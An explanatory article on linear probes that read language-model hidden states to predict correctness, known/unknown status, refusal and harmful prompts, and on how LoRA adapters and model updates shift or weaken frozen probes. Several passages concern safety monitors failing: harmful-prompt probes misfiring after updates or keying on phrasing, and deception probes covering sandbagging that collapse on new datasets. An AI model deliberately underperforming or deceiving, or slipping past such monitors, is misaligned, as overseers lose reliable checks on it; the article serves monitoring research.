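# Linear probes for correctness, known/unknown status and refusal in base and LoRA-adapted language models

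## Hidden states, linear probes, LoRA adapters and the three labels

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a neural network's internal numbers. For a language model, the property might be whether the answer it is about to give will be correct. Researchers fit the probe, which consists of one list of weights and an offset, on many examples without changing the model. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes those internal numbers anyway.

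Models usually change after someone has trained a probe on them. One common way to change a model is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for a new purpose and adds to the original ones. The adapted model has the same layers and width, so the old probe still fits and returns a score for every question. Whether that score means the same thing as it did on the original model depends on what the adapter changed and which property the probe had learned, which is harder to determine than it sounds.

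### Where a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for that token, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A model with about seven billion parameters typically has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a ten-token question gives 320 hidden states to choose from.

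Probes that predict something about an answer usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Attention, the component that moves information between positions, carries it only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's hidden state is the only one in the prompt that can draw on the whole question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) records the hidden state there to predict, before the model generates anything, whether it will answer correctly.

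"Last token" is a bit ambiguous, though, because a chat model's prompt usually ends with formatting that marks the start of the reply. One researcher may read at that formatting and another at the question mark. Some probes use every token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) look for cyber-attack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini models, and their baseline linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, and much of their paper is about replacing the average with something closer to a maximum.

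The individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The weights of a probe trained before the rotation would then point in the wrong direction, because they are meaningful only in the coordinates of the model that produced the probe's training data.

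### Two linear probes

Every linear probe computes the same kind of score from a hidden state h:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is the offset. We can think of w as a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The method for computing w differs between probes.

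Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It then looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum over all training examples of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a positive example (say, a question the model gets right) and 0 for a negative one. Confident mistakes cost the most. This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It can still overfit. With 4,096 weights and a few thousand questions, a logistic probe may latch on to accidents of the training set, which is why people usually penalise large weights and test on questions the probe has not seen.

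The mean-difference probe needs no optimiser at all. One averages the hidden states of the positive examples to get μ₊, averages those of the negative examples to get μ₋, and sets w = μ₊ − μ₋. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then compute

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, with μ = ½(μ₊ + μ₋)

This is still a weighted sum plus an offset, with the offset chosen so that the midpoint between the two averages scores zero. The two methods can give different directions. If an entry of the hidden state varies widely for reasons unrelated to the label, logistic regression can reduce its weight, but the mean-difference probe can't, because it uses only the averages. The mean-difference probe has little room to overfit, however, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report robust performance from as few as 160 training questions.

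### AUC, accuracy and the majority baseline

A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no prediction, and accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right. Even a useless probe can have high accuracy. The six models in *No Answer Needed* solve between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. For the weakest model, a probe that ignores the hidden state and always predicts failure is 89.3% accurate. This figure is the majority baseline, and a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without it.

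AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC), doesn't depend on a threshold or on the class balance. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so the always-failure probe gets 0.5. For example, if two correctly answered questions score 2.1 and 0.7 and two wrongly answered ones score 0.9 and −0.5, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold at zero, accuracy is also 0.75. If we add 10 to every score, the AUC is still 0.75, but the probe predicts "correct" for every question and accuracy falls to 0.5.

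An adapter can shift the probe's scores in a similar way, so the old threshold may not work on the adapted model even if the AUC is good.

### From image classifiers to language models

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since probes take measurements without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. On a small, untrained digit-recognition network, probes on the random features of the inner layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed on information that the network passes along but has not learned to use.

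In an early version of this idea, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the last token of a question. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.864 on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They fine-tuned the entire model together with the added output, so this was not a probe in the sense used here, and some of the signal may have come from that training.

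Their results also include a case where P(IK) ranked questions well but its probabilities were badly scaled. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.928 on arithmetic and a Brier score of 0.194 (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better). After training on a mixture that included arithmetic, the AUC rose only to 0.987, but the Brier score dropped to 0.042.

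Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its hidden-layer activations. The classifier predicted whether a statement such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" was true, and they always tested it on a topic missing from its training data. On sets where half the statements were true and half were false, average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Later work found that linear classifiers could also do this task, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*.

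### Three labels for one question

Whether a written statement is true depends on the world, whereas the labels that matter for a model's own answers describe the model, and several of them are easy to confuse. One question in *No Answer Needed* asks what year the writer A. A. Milne was born. The correct answer is 1882, but Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model, answered 1892. The probe's score for this question was at the high end of its scores for wrong answers.

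The correctness label records whether a given model answers a given question correctly, and for Milne it is "wrong". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have each model answer once at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, and compare the result with the reference answer.

The known/unknown label records whether the model can produce the right answer at all, which can't be determined from a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1, where the wording and content can vary between tries, and counted a question as known if more than half were right. If a model gave Milne's birth year correctly as 1882 in four of 30 tries, the question would be unknown under that rule but known under a looser rule that requires only one correct answer. Two papers that report known/unknown probes can therefore label many of the same questions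 differently.

The refusal label records only whether the model declined to answer. The table shows how the three labels differ from one another on invented samples for the Milne question.

| Answers when the model tries 30 times | Reply it gives | Correctness | Known/unknown | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 say 1882 | "1882" | right | known | no |
| 27 say 1882 | "I don't know" | usually counted as wrong | known | yes |
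| scattered over many years | "1892", stated confidently | wrong | unknown | no |
| scattered over many years | "1882", by luck | right | unknown | no |
| scattered over many years | "I don't know" | usually counted as wrong | unknown | yes |

The third row is a confabulation, a fluent and confident answer that is false. The second row makes known/unknown status hard to measure. If a model says "I don't know" in 28 of 30 samples, a simple count of correct answers will suggest that it doesn't know, however well it does when a prompt pushes it to answer. Known/unknown labels for a model that refuses a lot need such a prompt, or they become refusal labels.

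Luck can also distort the labels. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it will be right about 75% of the time and so appear to know the answer. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid them.

"I don't know" replies also make it harder to separate correctness from refusal. *No Answer Needed* counts them as incorrect during training, and they fall at the extreme low end of the probe's scores. This is partly expected, because the probe was trained on them as negatives. But they score even lower than wrong answers, which had the same label, so the paper's interpretation of the direction as a kind of confidence seems reasonable to me.

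[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled: it should end "so the reading of the direction as a kind of confidence seems reasonable."]

A model's answers can also differ from the information in its hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will pick. The second probe is often more than 90% accurate. The first is more accurate than the model itself on the benchmarks, so the two probes must disagree on some questions. This suggests such a difference, although a probe trained on reference answers may also pick up patterns in the benchmark that the model never uses.

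### Two kinds of refusal

A model gives a knowledge refusal when it declines the Milne question because it cannot produce the year, and a safety refusal when it declines to write malware because it treats the request as harmful. Both replies may open with "I can't", so a crude text match will put them in the same class. But the reasons differ, and there is no obvious reason to expect a probe for one to work for the other.

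Many probes described as safety refusal probes were trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, without anyone checking how the model replied. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, openly present their Gemini probes as detectors of harmful input, trained on labels for whether a prompt is a cyber attack. They want a separate monitor because training models to reject harmful requests does not work reliably enough, so some harmful prompts get an answer. Models also refuse some harmless requests that look like attacks. A harmfulness probe and a true refusal probe will agree on the easy prompts but disagree on these two kinds.

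### LoRA adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The product BA has the same shape as W but rank at most r, so it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. The rank r is small, such as 8 or 16, and the constant α scales the update.

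*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters a LoRA adapter trains per matrix as the rank r times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. Its rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original matrix.

A developer also chooses which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output of each attention layer. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) adapts all four attention matrices of Google's Gemma-2-9B with α = 2r. At rank 16, this trains 17.9 million parameters, 0.193% of the total. Other developers also adapt the feed-forward matrices.

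After training, one can keep the adapter separate or merge it, which means computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same function either way, so merging by itself makes no difference to a probe. Separate adapters are easy to swap and take little storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 take about 354 GB as one base model plus adapters, compared with 35 TB as full copies. Someone who runs a hundred adapters on one base model would want to use the same probe for all of them.

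The base model here is the model that receives the adapter, and it may already be instruction-tuned. LoRA training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. A frozen probe keeps the weights, scaling and threshold it had on the base model, so at that point it gives the same scores on both models. The scores can differ only after training changes B.

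## How a LoRA update changes the score of a fixed probe

Once training has changed B, a question that gave the hidden state h in the base model gives a different hidden state, h′, in the adapted one. A frozen probe applies the same w and b to both, so the offset cancels when we subtract the scores:

score(h′) − score(h) = (w·h′ + b) − (w·h + b) = w·(h′ − h)

Researchers call h′ − h the drift. It has thousands of components, but only movement along w changes the probe's score. As Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, an adapter can move a hidden state a long way at right angles to w without changing the score. The same algebra applies to the model's output layer. Wu (2026) shows in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* that while this layer stays frozen, the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens changes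 by exactly the drift's projection onto one fixed direction.

Many probes first standardise the hidden state by subtracting each coordinate's average over the training questions and dividing by its standard deviation. A frozen probe keeps its original scaling, so the formula still holds once we divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation.

AUC depends on the gap between the probe's scores for a positive example p and a negative example n. The adapter changes this gap by w·(drift of p − drift of n). If the adapter moves every hidden state by the same vector, the gap stays the same for every pair. AUC is then unchanged, whatever the vector's length, but the original threshold may no longer suit the shifted scores.

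### Where the change starts and how it spreads

Layers run in order, so an adapter cannot affect anything upstream of the first matrix it modifies. Suppose a developer adapts only layers 16 to 31 of a model whose 32 layers run from 0 to 31. The hidden states after layers 0 to 15 are then identical in the two models, and so is the score of any probe that reads them. (Its AUC for correctness can still change, because the later layers may now produce different answers and so different labels.)

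This gives a sanity check that needs no labels. If hidden states upstream of the adapter differ, the two runs must differ in something other than the adapter, such as the prompt format, the numerical precision or the layer index. When the adapter covers every layer, only the embeddings are left to compare. Tsatsos notes that the HuggingFace library returns the embeddings as entry 0 of its list of hidden states, so it is easy to be off by one layer.

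Wu's measurements include a case of this kind, though not with LoRA. In one part of the experiment, Wu trained only a memory table that the model reads at its second layer, and the drift after the first layer was exactly 0%. An untrained LoRA adapter should leave the activations unchanged at every layer, since B is still zero. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, confirmed that their untrained adapters reproduced the base model's activations bit for bit at all 17 layers they recorded. But when they ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU, the activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers. The rate at which the probe flagged harmless prompts changed by less than 0.3%, but getting an exact match requires the same hardware for both runs.

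Downstream of the first adapted matrix, the change is at first quite restricted. An attention layer's output matrix writes straight into the residual stream. If its input is x, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx, which is always a combination of the r columns of B. With rank 16, the added vector lies in the same 16 or fewer dimensions for every question. Its direct effect on the probe is

w·(α/r)BAx = (α/r)(Bᵀw)·(Ax)

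where Bᵀw is a list of only r numbers, which we can compute from the weights without running the model. If they are all zero, this matrix has no direct effect on the score.

It can still have an indirect effect. Every later layer receives a changed input and so computes a different update, even if it has no adapter of its own. Adapted query and key matrices also change how much weight each token position gets, and this happens inside a nonlinear function, so the result doesn't have to stay within r dimensions. Wu separates the two sources exactly. If F and F′ are a layer's full map before and after training, h is its original input and e is the drift that enters it, then

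drift leaving the layer = [F′(h) − F(h)] + [F′(h + e) − F′(h)]

The first bracket is the drift caused by the layer's own weight changes, and the second is the drift carried forward from earlier layers. In a layer with no adapter, the first bracket is zero, but the second usually isn't.

Prasanth K writes the difference between adapted and base hidden states as BAx. This holds for one adapted matrix with an unchanged input, but not for a difference measured many layers later. Prasanth K also reports that the measured difference varies in every coordinate of the residual stream, and concludes that it isn't limited to a low-dimensional subspace. The conclusion is probably right, but this is weak evidence for it, because movement along a single direction with a nonzero component in every coordinate would also vary in every coordinate.

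### How far LoRA adapters move hidden states

In Prasanth K's adapters for Gemma-2-9B, the average length of the drift at rank 16 grew from 19 after layer 5 to 66 after layer 18 and 321 after layer 38. Prasanth K doesn't report the length of the base hidden states, which often grows with depth too, so we can't tell how much the drift grew relative to them. The adapters were also so weak that the adapted models produced the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

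Wu trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer model, on seven tasks in a row, each on word inflection in a different language, such as Navajo or Albanian. Wu then measured drift on mathematics and programming problems that were not part of the training, and reports it as a percentage of the size of the original hidden states. The "shared" columns below are for one rank-16 adapter trained through all seven tasks, and the "merged" columns are for a new adapter for each task, merged into the model before the next task.

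| After layer | Shared, mathematics | Shared, code | Merged, mathematics | Merged, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| 12 | 40% | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| 24 | 57% | 25% | 34% | 20% |
| 36 | 139% | 42% | 85% | 35% |
| 48 | 100% | 39% | 81% | 35% |

Among these layers, drift peaks at layer 36 and then falls, most clearly for the shared adapter on mathematics. Later layers can partly cancel what earlier ones added. A figure above 100% means that the typical change was longer than the hidden state. Most people who reuse a probe will have trained one adapter on one task, so Wu's measurements after the first task are more relevant to them. Just before the output layer, those measurements show drift of about 45% on mathematics and 25% on code. All these measurements come from a single training run of each kind.

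A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean more drift. In Prasanth K's experiment, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the average drift after layer 38 only from 321 to 331. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) held the rank at 8 and raised the scale of the adapter's initial weights from 0.001 to 0.1, which increased the paper's drift measure from 0.06% to 44.2%. This is because, according to Wu's algebra, the size of the disturbance depends on how large the update is in each of its directions and how strongly the layer's inputs project onto them, and the number of directions doesn't determine either.

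The shared adapter moved the mathematics hidden states furthest of all, yet the model's loss on the reference solutions went down, so large drift does not always harm the model.

Only the part of the drift along w changes a fixed probe's score. Shire and Kim measured this part for LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, using a probe that detects harmful prompts. They averaged the shift in the harmless prompts' activations after layer 12, with each coordinate in units of its standard deviation. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the shift had length 28.9 and a cosine of −0.0013 with the probe direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it had length 51.2 and a cosine of 0.041. Both shifts are nearly perpendicular to the probe direction, as almost any direction would be in this space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine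 of about 0.012.

Multiplying the length of each shift by its cosine with the probe direction gives the distance the average harmless prompt moved along that direction. The Alpaca adapter moved it about 0.04 units backward, and the safety adapter (PKU-SafeRLHF) moved it about 2.1 units forward. The safety adapter's total shift is less than twice as long as the Alpaca adapter's, but its component along the probe direction is over 50 times as large. At the worst layer for each adapter, the frozen threshold flagged harmless prompts at 1.6 times the intended rate with the Alpaca adapter and 21 times with the safety adapter.

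### Four ways a frozen probe can fail

A two-dimensional example shows how drift can change a probe's results. Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first coordinate and the threshold is zero. Positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred at (1, 0) and negative examples follow one centred at (−1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes are equally common.

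The distance between the two average scores, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"). Here it is 2. To get the AUC, we subtract the score of a random negative from that of a random positive. The difference is Gaussian with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the two independent spreads add. The chance that it is above zero is therefore

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For d′ = 2 this gives 0.92. Accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.84, since each class average lies one standard deviation from the threshold.

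Now suppose an adapter changes the clouds in one of four ways, while every question keeps its label.

**Shift.** Both classes' activations move by +1.5 along w, so their mean scores become 2.5 and 0.5. The gap between the means is still 2 and AUC is still 0.92. However, the probe now classifies 99% of positives but only 31% of negatives correctly, and accuracy falls to 0.65.

**Rotation.** The line between the two averages turns by 60°, which puts them at ±(0.5, 0.87). They are now 1 apart along w, so the frozen probe's AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. A refit probe can reach 0.92 again.

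**Loss.** The two averages move closer together, to ±0.25 along w. This makes d′ 0.5 for any linear probe, so frozen and refit probes both get an AUC of 0.64.

In a **reversal**, the two classes' clusters of activations swap places. The frozen probe then ranks most pairs of examples from opposite classes in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.08, while a refit probe gets 0.92.

| What the adapter did | Frozen AUC | Frozen accuracy | Refit AUC |
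|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Shift | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Loss | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reversal | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The frozen probe's AUC can't distinguish rotation from loss. A rotation of about 75.5° would also lower it to 0.64, and only the refit probe would show that the two classes are still as far apart as before. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, recovered most of the lost AUC by retraining probes on the updated models' activations, which suggests that most of the linearly readable information was still there. Even a low refit AUC shows only that the information is no longer available to linear probes at that layer, since it may survive in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

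Real adapters can combine these effects. If the clouds rotate by 60° and also shift by 1.5, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.76, the same as for rotation alone, but its accuracy is 0.57 instead of 0.69. When accuracy is much lower than expected from the AUC, the threshold is probably wrong as well.

Shire and Kim found a clear example of a nearly pure shift in probe scores, although the updated model was a released instruction-tuned model rather than one with a LoRA adapter. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base Mistral-7B, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied it unchanged to the instruction-tuned version. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. Scores can also shift downward. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts above the unchanged threshold fell from 74% to 37%,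 and AUC again hardly changed.

The scores also spread out or bunch up. Stretching them all by the same positive factor, like shifting them, doesn't change AUC, but it changes how many lie beyond the threshold. Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in the false alarm rate these two effects explain, using 120 combinations of model update, dataset and layer where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Giving the old scores the new average and spread reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 103 combinations. Giving them only the new average did so in 32. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the change only after the fact.

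### Why the angle is a poor guide

For round clouds, turning the class difference by an angle θ away from w multiplies the gap along w by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged. A frozen probe's d′ is therefore cos θ times that of a refit probe, which is half at 60°, as in the example. The smaller angles that Tsatsos measured after distillation and instruction tuning, 17° to 35°, would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to between 0.91 and 0.88.

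Tsatsos compared this prediction with real activations, using probes for harmful requests on four base models and their distilled successors (the same models trained further on a stronger model's outputs). Based on cos θ, the frozen probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. The excess is uncertain, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory. Its error interval includes zero for three of the four families, and the differences went in both directions on instruction-tuned successors.

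There are good reasons not to expect the formula to hold, though. It assumes that w points along the base model's class difference, whereas logistic regression often chooses another direction. It also assumes round clouds, and hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. We can see the effect by going back to the 60° rotation and changing only the spread in the second coordinate, which the frozen probe ignores. Its AUC stays at 0.76 throughout. The best refit probe, however, gets

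d′ = √(1² + (1.73/σ)²)

where σ is that spread and 1.73 is the distance between the averages in the second coordinate. With σ = 3, the second coordinate is too noisy to help much, so the refit d′ is only 1.15 and the frozen probe keeps 87% of it. With σ = 1/3, the refit d′ is 5.29 and the frozen probe keeps 19%. The angle is 60° in both cases.

The angle between two directions also depends on how we scale the coordinates. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, which is an angle of 37°. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and we divide by it, the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In language models, a few coordinates have very large values and can dominate an unscaled cosine. For one of Tsatsos's model families, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unscaled cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on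 which prompts Tsatsos left out. After dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, the average cosine was 0.82, with an error of about 0.01.

The change in the probe's score, w·(h′ − h), doesn't depend on how the coordinates are scaled, as long as the weights are scaled to match. For example, it stays the same if we divide a coordinate by 3 and multiply its weight by 3. Drift that is exactly perpendicular to w therefore stays perpendicular after rescaling, but a cosine of 0.04 between the drift and w may become quite different.

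## How to test a probe within a model and carry it to an adapter

We can't predict from the geometry alone how well a frozen probe will do on an adapted model, so we have to run it on that model's hidden states and compare its scores with known labels. We test the probe on the base model first, because a low AUC on the adapted model is evidence about the adapter only if the probe worked on the base model, and for the reason we think it did.

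### Labels and splits

The labels should come from the model's own answers. Known/unknown labels stay noisy near the cut-off even with repeated sampling. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its share of correct answers in 30 tries typically varies by about nine percentage points, so a "more than half" rule could label the question either way. One can estimate this noise by labeling each question twice, from separate halves of the samples, and counting how often the labels agree.

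Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is a popular baseline for predicting errors, but it gets an unfair advantage if the same answers also determine the label. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) avoids this by using 18 answers per prompt, nine to determine the label and the other nine to measure disagreement.

The next step is to split the questions into training and test sets. If one question about A. A. Milne is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can do well just by recognising Milne. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using ScientistQA, which has several questions about each scientist. On a Llama model, a hidden-state probe had an AUC of 0.904 when they split the questions at random and 0.765 when they kept all questions about one person in the same set. (Their text gives 0.730 for the lower figure.) The AUC fell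 from 0.867 to 0.681 on Mistral and from 0.863 to 0.713 on Qwen. Some of the gap may have another cause, because they averaged the grouped results over five folds but used single held-out sets for the random splits.

A bad split can also make a probe look worse than it is. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on NQ-Swap, which stores each example in two versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, and held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping both versions in the same split raised it to 56%. Questions built from one template should stay together for the same reason.

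### Layer, scaling and uncertainty

Only the training questions should influence the choice of layer, the penalty on large weights and the scaling. Five-fold cross-validation holds out each fifth of the questions in turn, so the averages and standard deviations used for scaling should be recomputed from the other four fifths each time.

The choice of layer can determine whether a probe works. Yen tested the NQ-Swap probe on 170 claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies containing an altered year. The task was to distinguish claims in which the model had copied the altered year from those in which it had restored the true one. The probe's AUC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22.

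Even 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Yen also scored the claims with 1,000 random directions, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of their AUCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Random directions have an AUC of 0.5 on average, but a single direction can be far from that average when the set of examples is small and highly structured. Testing 21 layers also makes it easy to find a high value by luck. After Yen corrected for the number of layers, only layer 28 still beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.

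The layer chosen on training data can still be a poor one. Yen's probe was more accurate on held-out NQ-Swap examples at layer 20 than at layer 28 (88% against 82%), but its AUC on the claims was only 0.63 at layer 20. Choosing the layer on training data does keep the test results out of the decision, and Yen also recommends reporting the AUC at every layer.

AUC should be reported with a metric that depends on the threshold, such as balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classifies correctly, so a probe that always predicts failure gets 0.5 however rare success is. The threshold should be chosen on a third set of questions, separate from the training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues also take their validation prompts from a different distribution than their test prompts.

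To estimate the uncertainty in the AUC, one can resample the test set with replacement many times and recompute the AUC each time (a bootstrap). The resampling should draw whole people or templates rather than single questions, because questions that share a person or template are not independent. Resampling by person hardly changed the interval in Yen's data, since 67 positive claims came from 63 people.

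### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling all the labels and rerunning the whole procedure is a simple check for mistakes. The AUC should then average about 0.5, and a consistently higher value suggests a mistake such as test labels leaking into training. But shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe identifies people, because each question about Milne gets an independent random label, so identifying him no longer helps predict the label.

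Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure memorisation. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words.

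| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

They call the difference selectivity. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise so much that its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one of the better arguments for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot.

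For questions about people, the equivalent is to give each person a random label and use it for all of that person's questions. A probe that identifies individual people will then score well on a random split but only at chance on a split by person, because none of the test people appear in its training data.

The same idea works for other nuisance variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels within each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had an AUC 0.284 higher on average than probes trained on the shuffled labels. A similar test for a correctness probe could shuffle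 the labels within each topic.

Selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% accuracy on a control task with random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The hidden states contain word identity, so a probe that extracts information well may also do well on the control task.

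### How much the words alone predict

A probe can pass all these checks and still provide no information beyond what is in the question's wording. For example, questions about obscure people are harder, so a classifier given only the question's text can partly predict which answers will be wrong.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this for probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they had trained on. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, were 84% to 100% accurate on the same data, and mostly above 95%. These datasets were therefore too easy for the probes' accuracy to reveal much about the hidden states, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues as the classifiers.

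Wang and colleagues then made the malicious prompts harmless without changing their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. When they also rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how people phrase malicious requests.

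*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the related claim that, after controlling for cues in the question, the model's own contribution to predicting its factual errors is substantially smaller than earlier work had reported. For predicting correctness, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that the hidden state adds at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

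Gains this small should be judged by the interval around the difference between probe and baseline, computed on the same test questions. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict when a language model will be misled by shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a text classifier that weights words by their rarity. It was only 0.033 higher than that of a classifier fitted to the uncertainty in the model's output, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper's 135 families of problems were too few to show whether the probe was better than the uncertainty classifier.

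Word counts are also a weak baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758 before the model had stated an answer, but across questions it did not beat every classifier trained on the visible text. Among those classifiers, a fine-tuned language model did better than the simpler ones.

### Trying another dataset

A text-only baseline from the same dataset may rely on the same shortcuts as the probe, so the probe also needs testing on a different dataset. One forum author tested deception probes this way on five open models with one to nine billion parameters. The three datasets came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and covered roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91.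 Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468.

Probes trained on roleplaying did particularly badly on sandbagging. Their AUCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. The difference in format may be one reason, since the roleplaying data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Also, a 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses and the small models only processed them, so the labels describe another model's deception. Probes trained on each model's own answers might transfer better.

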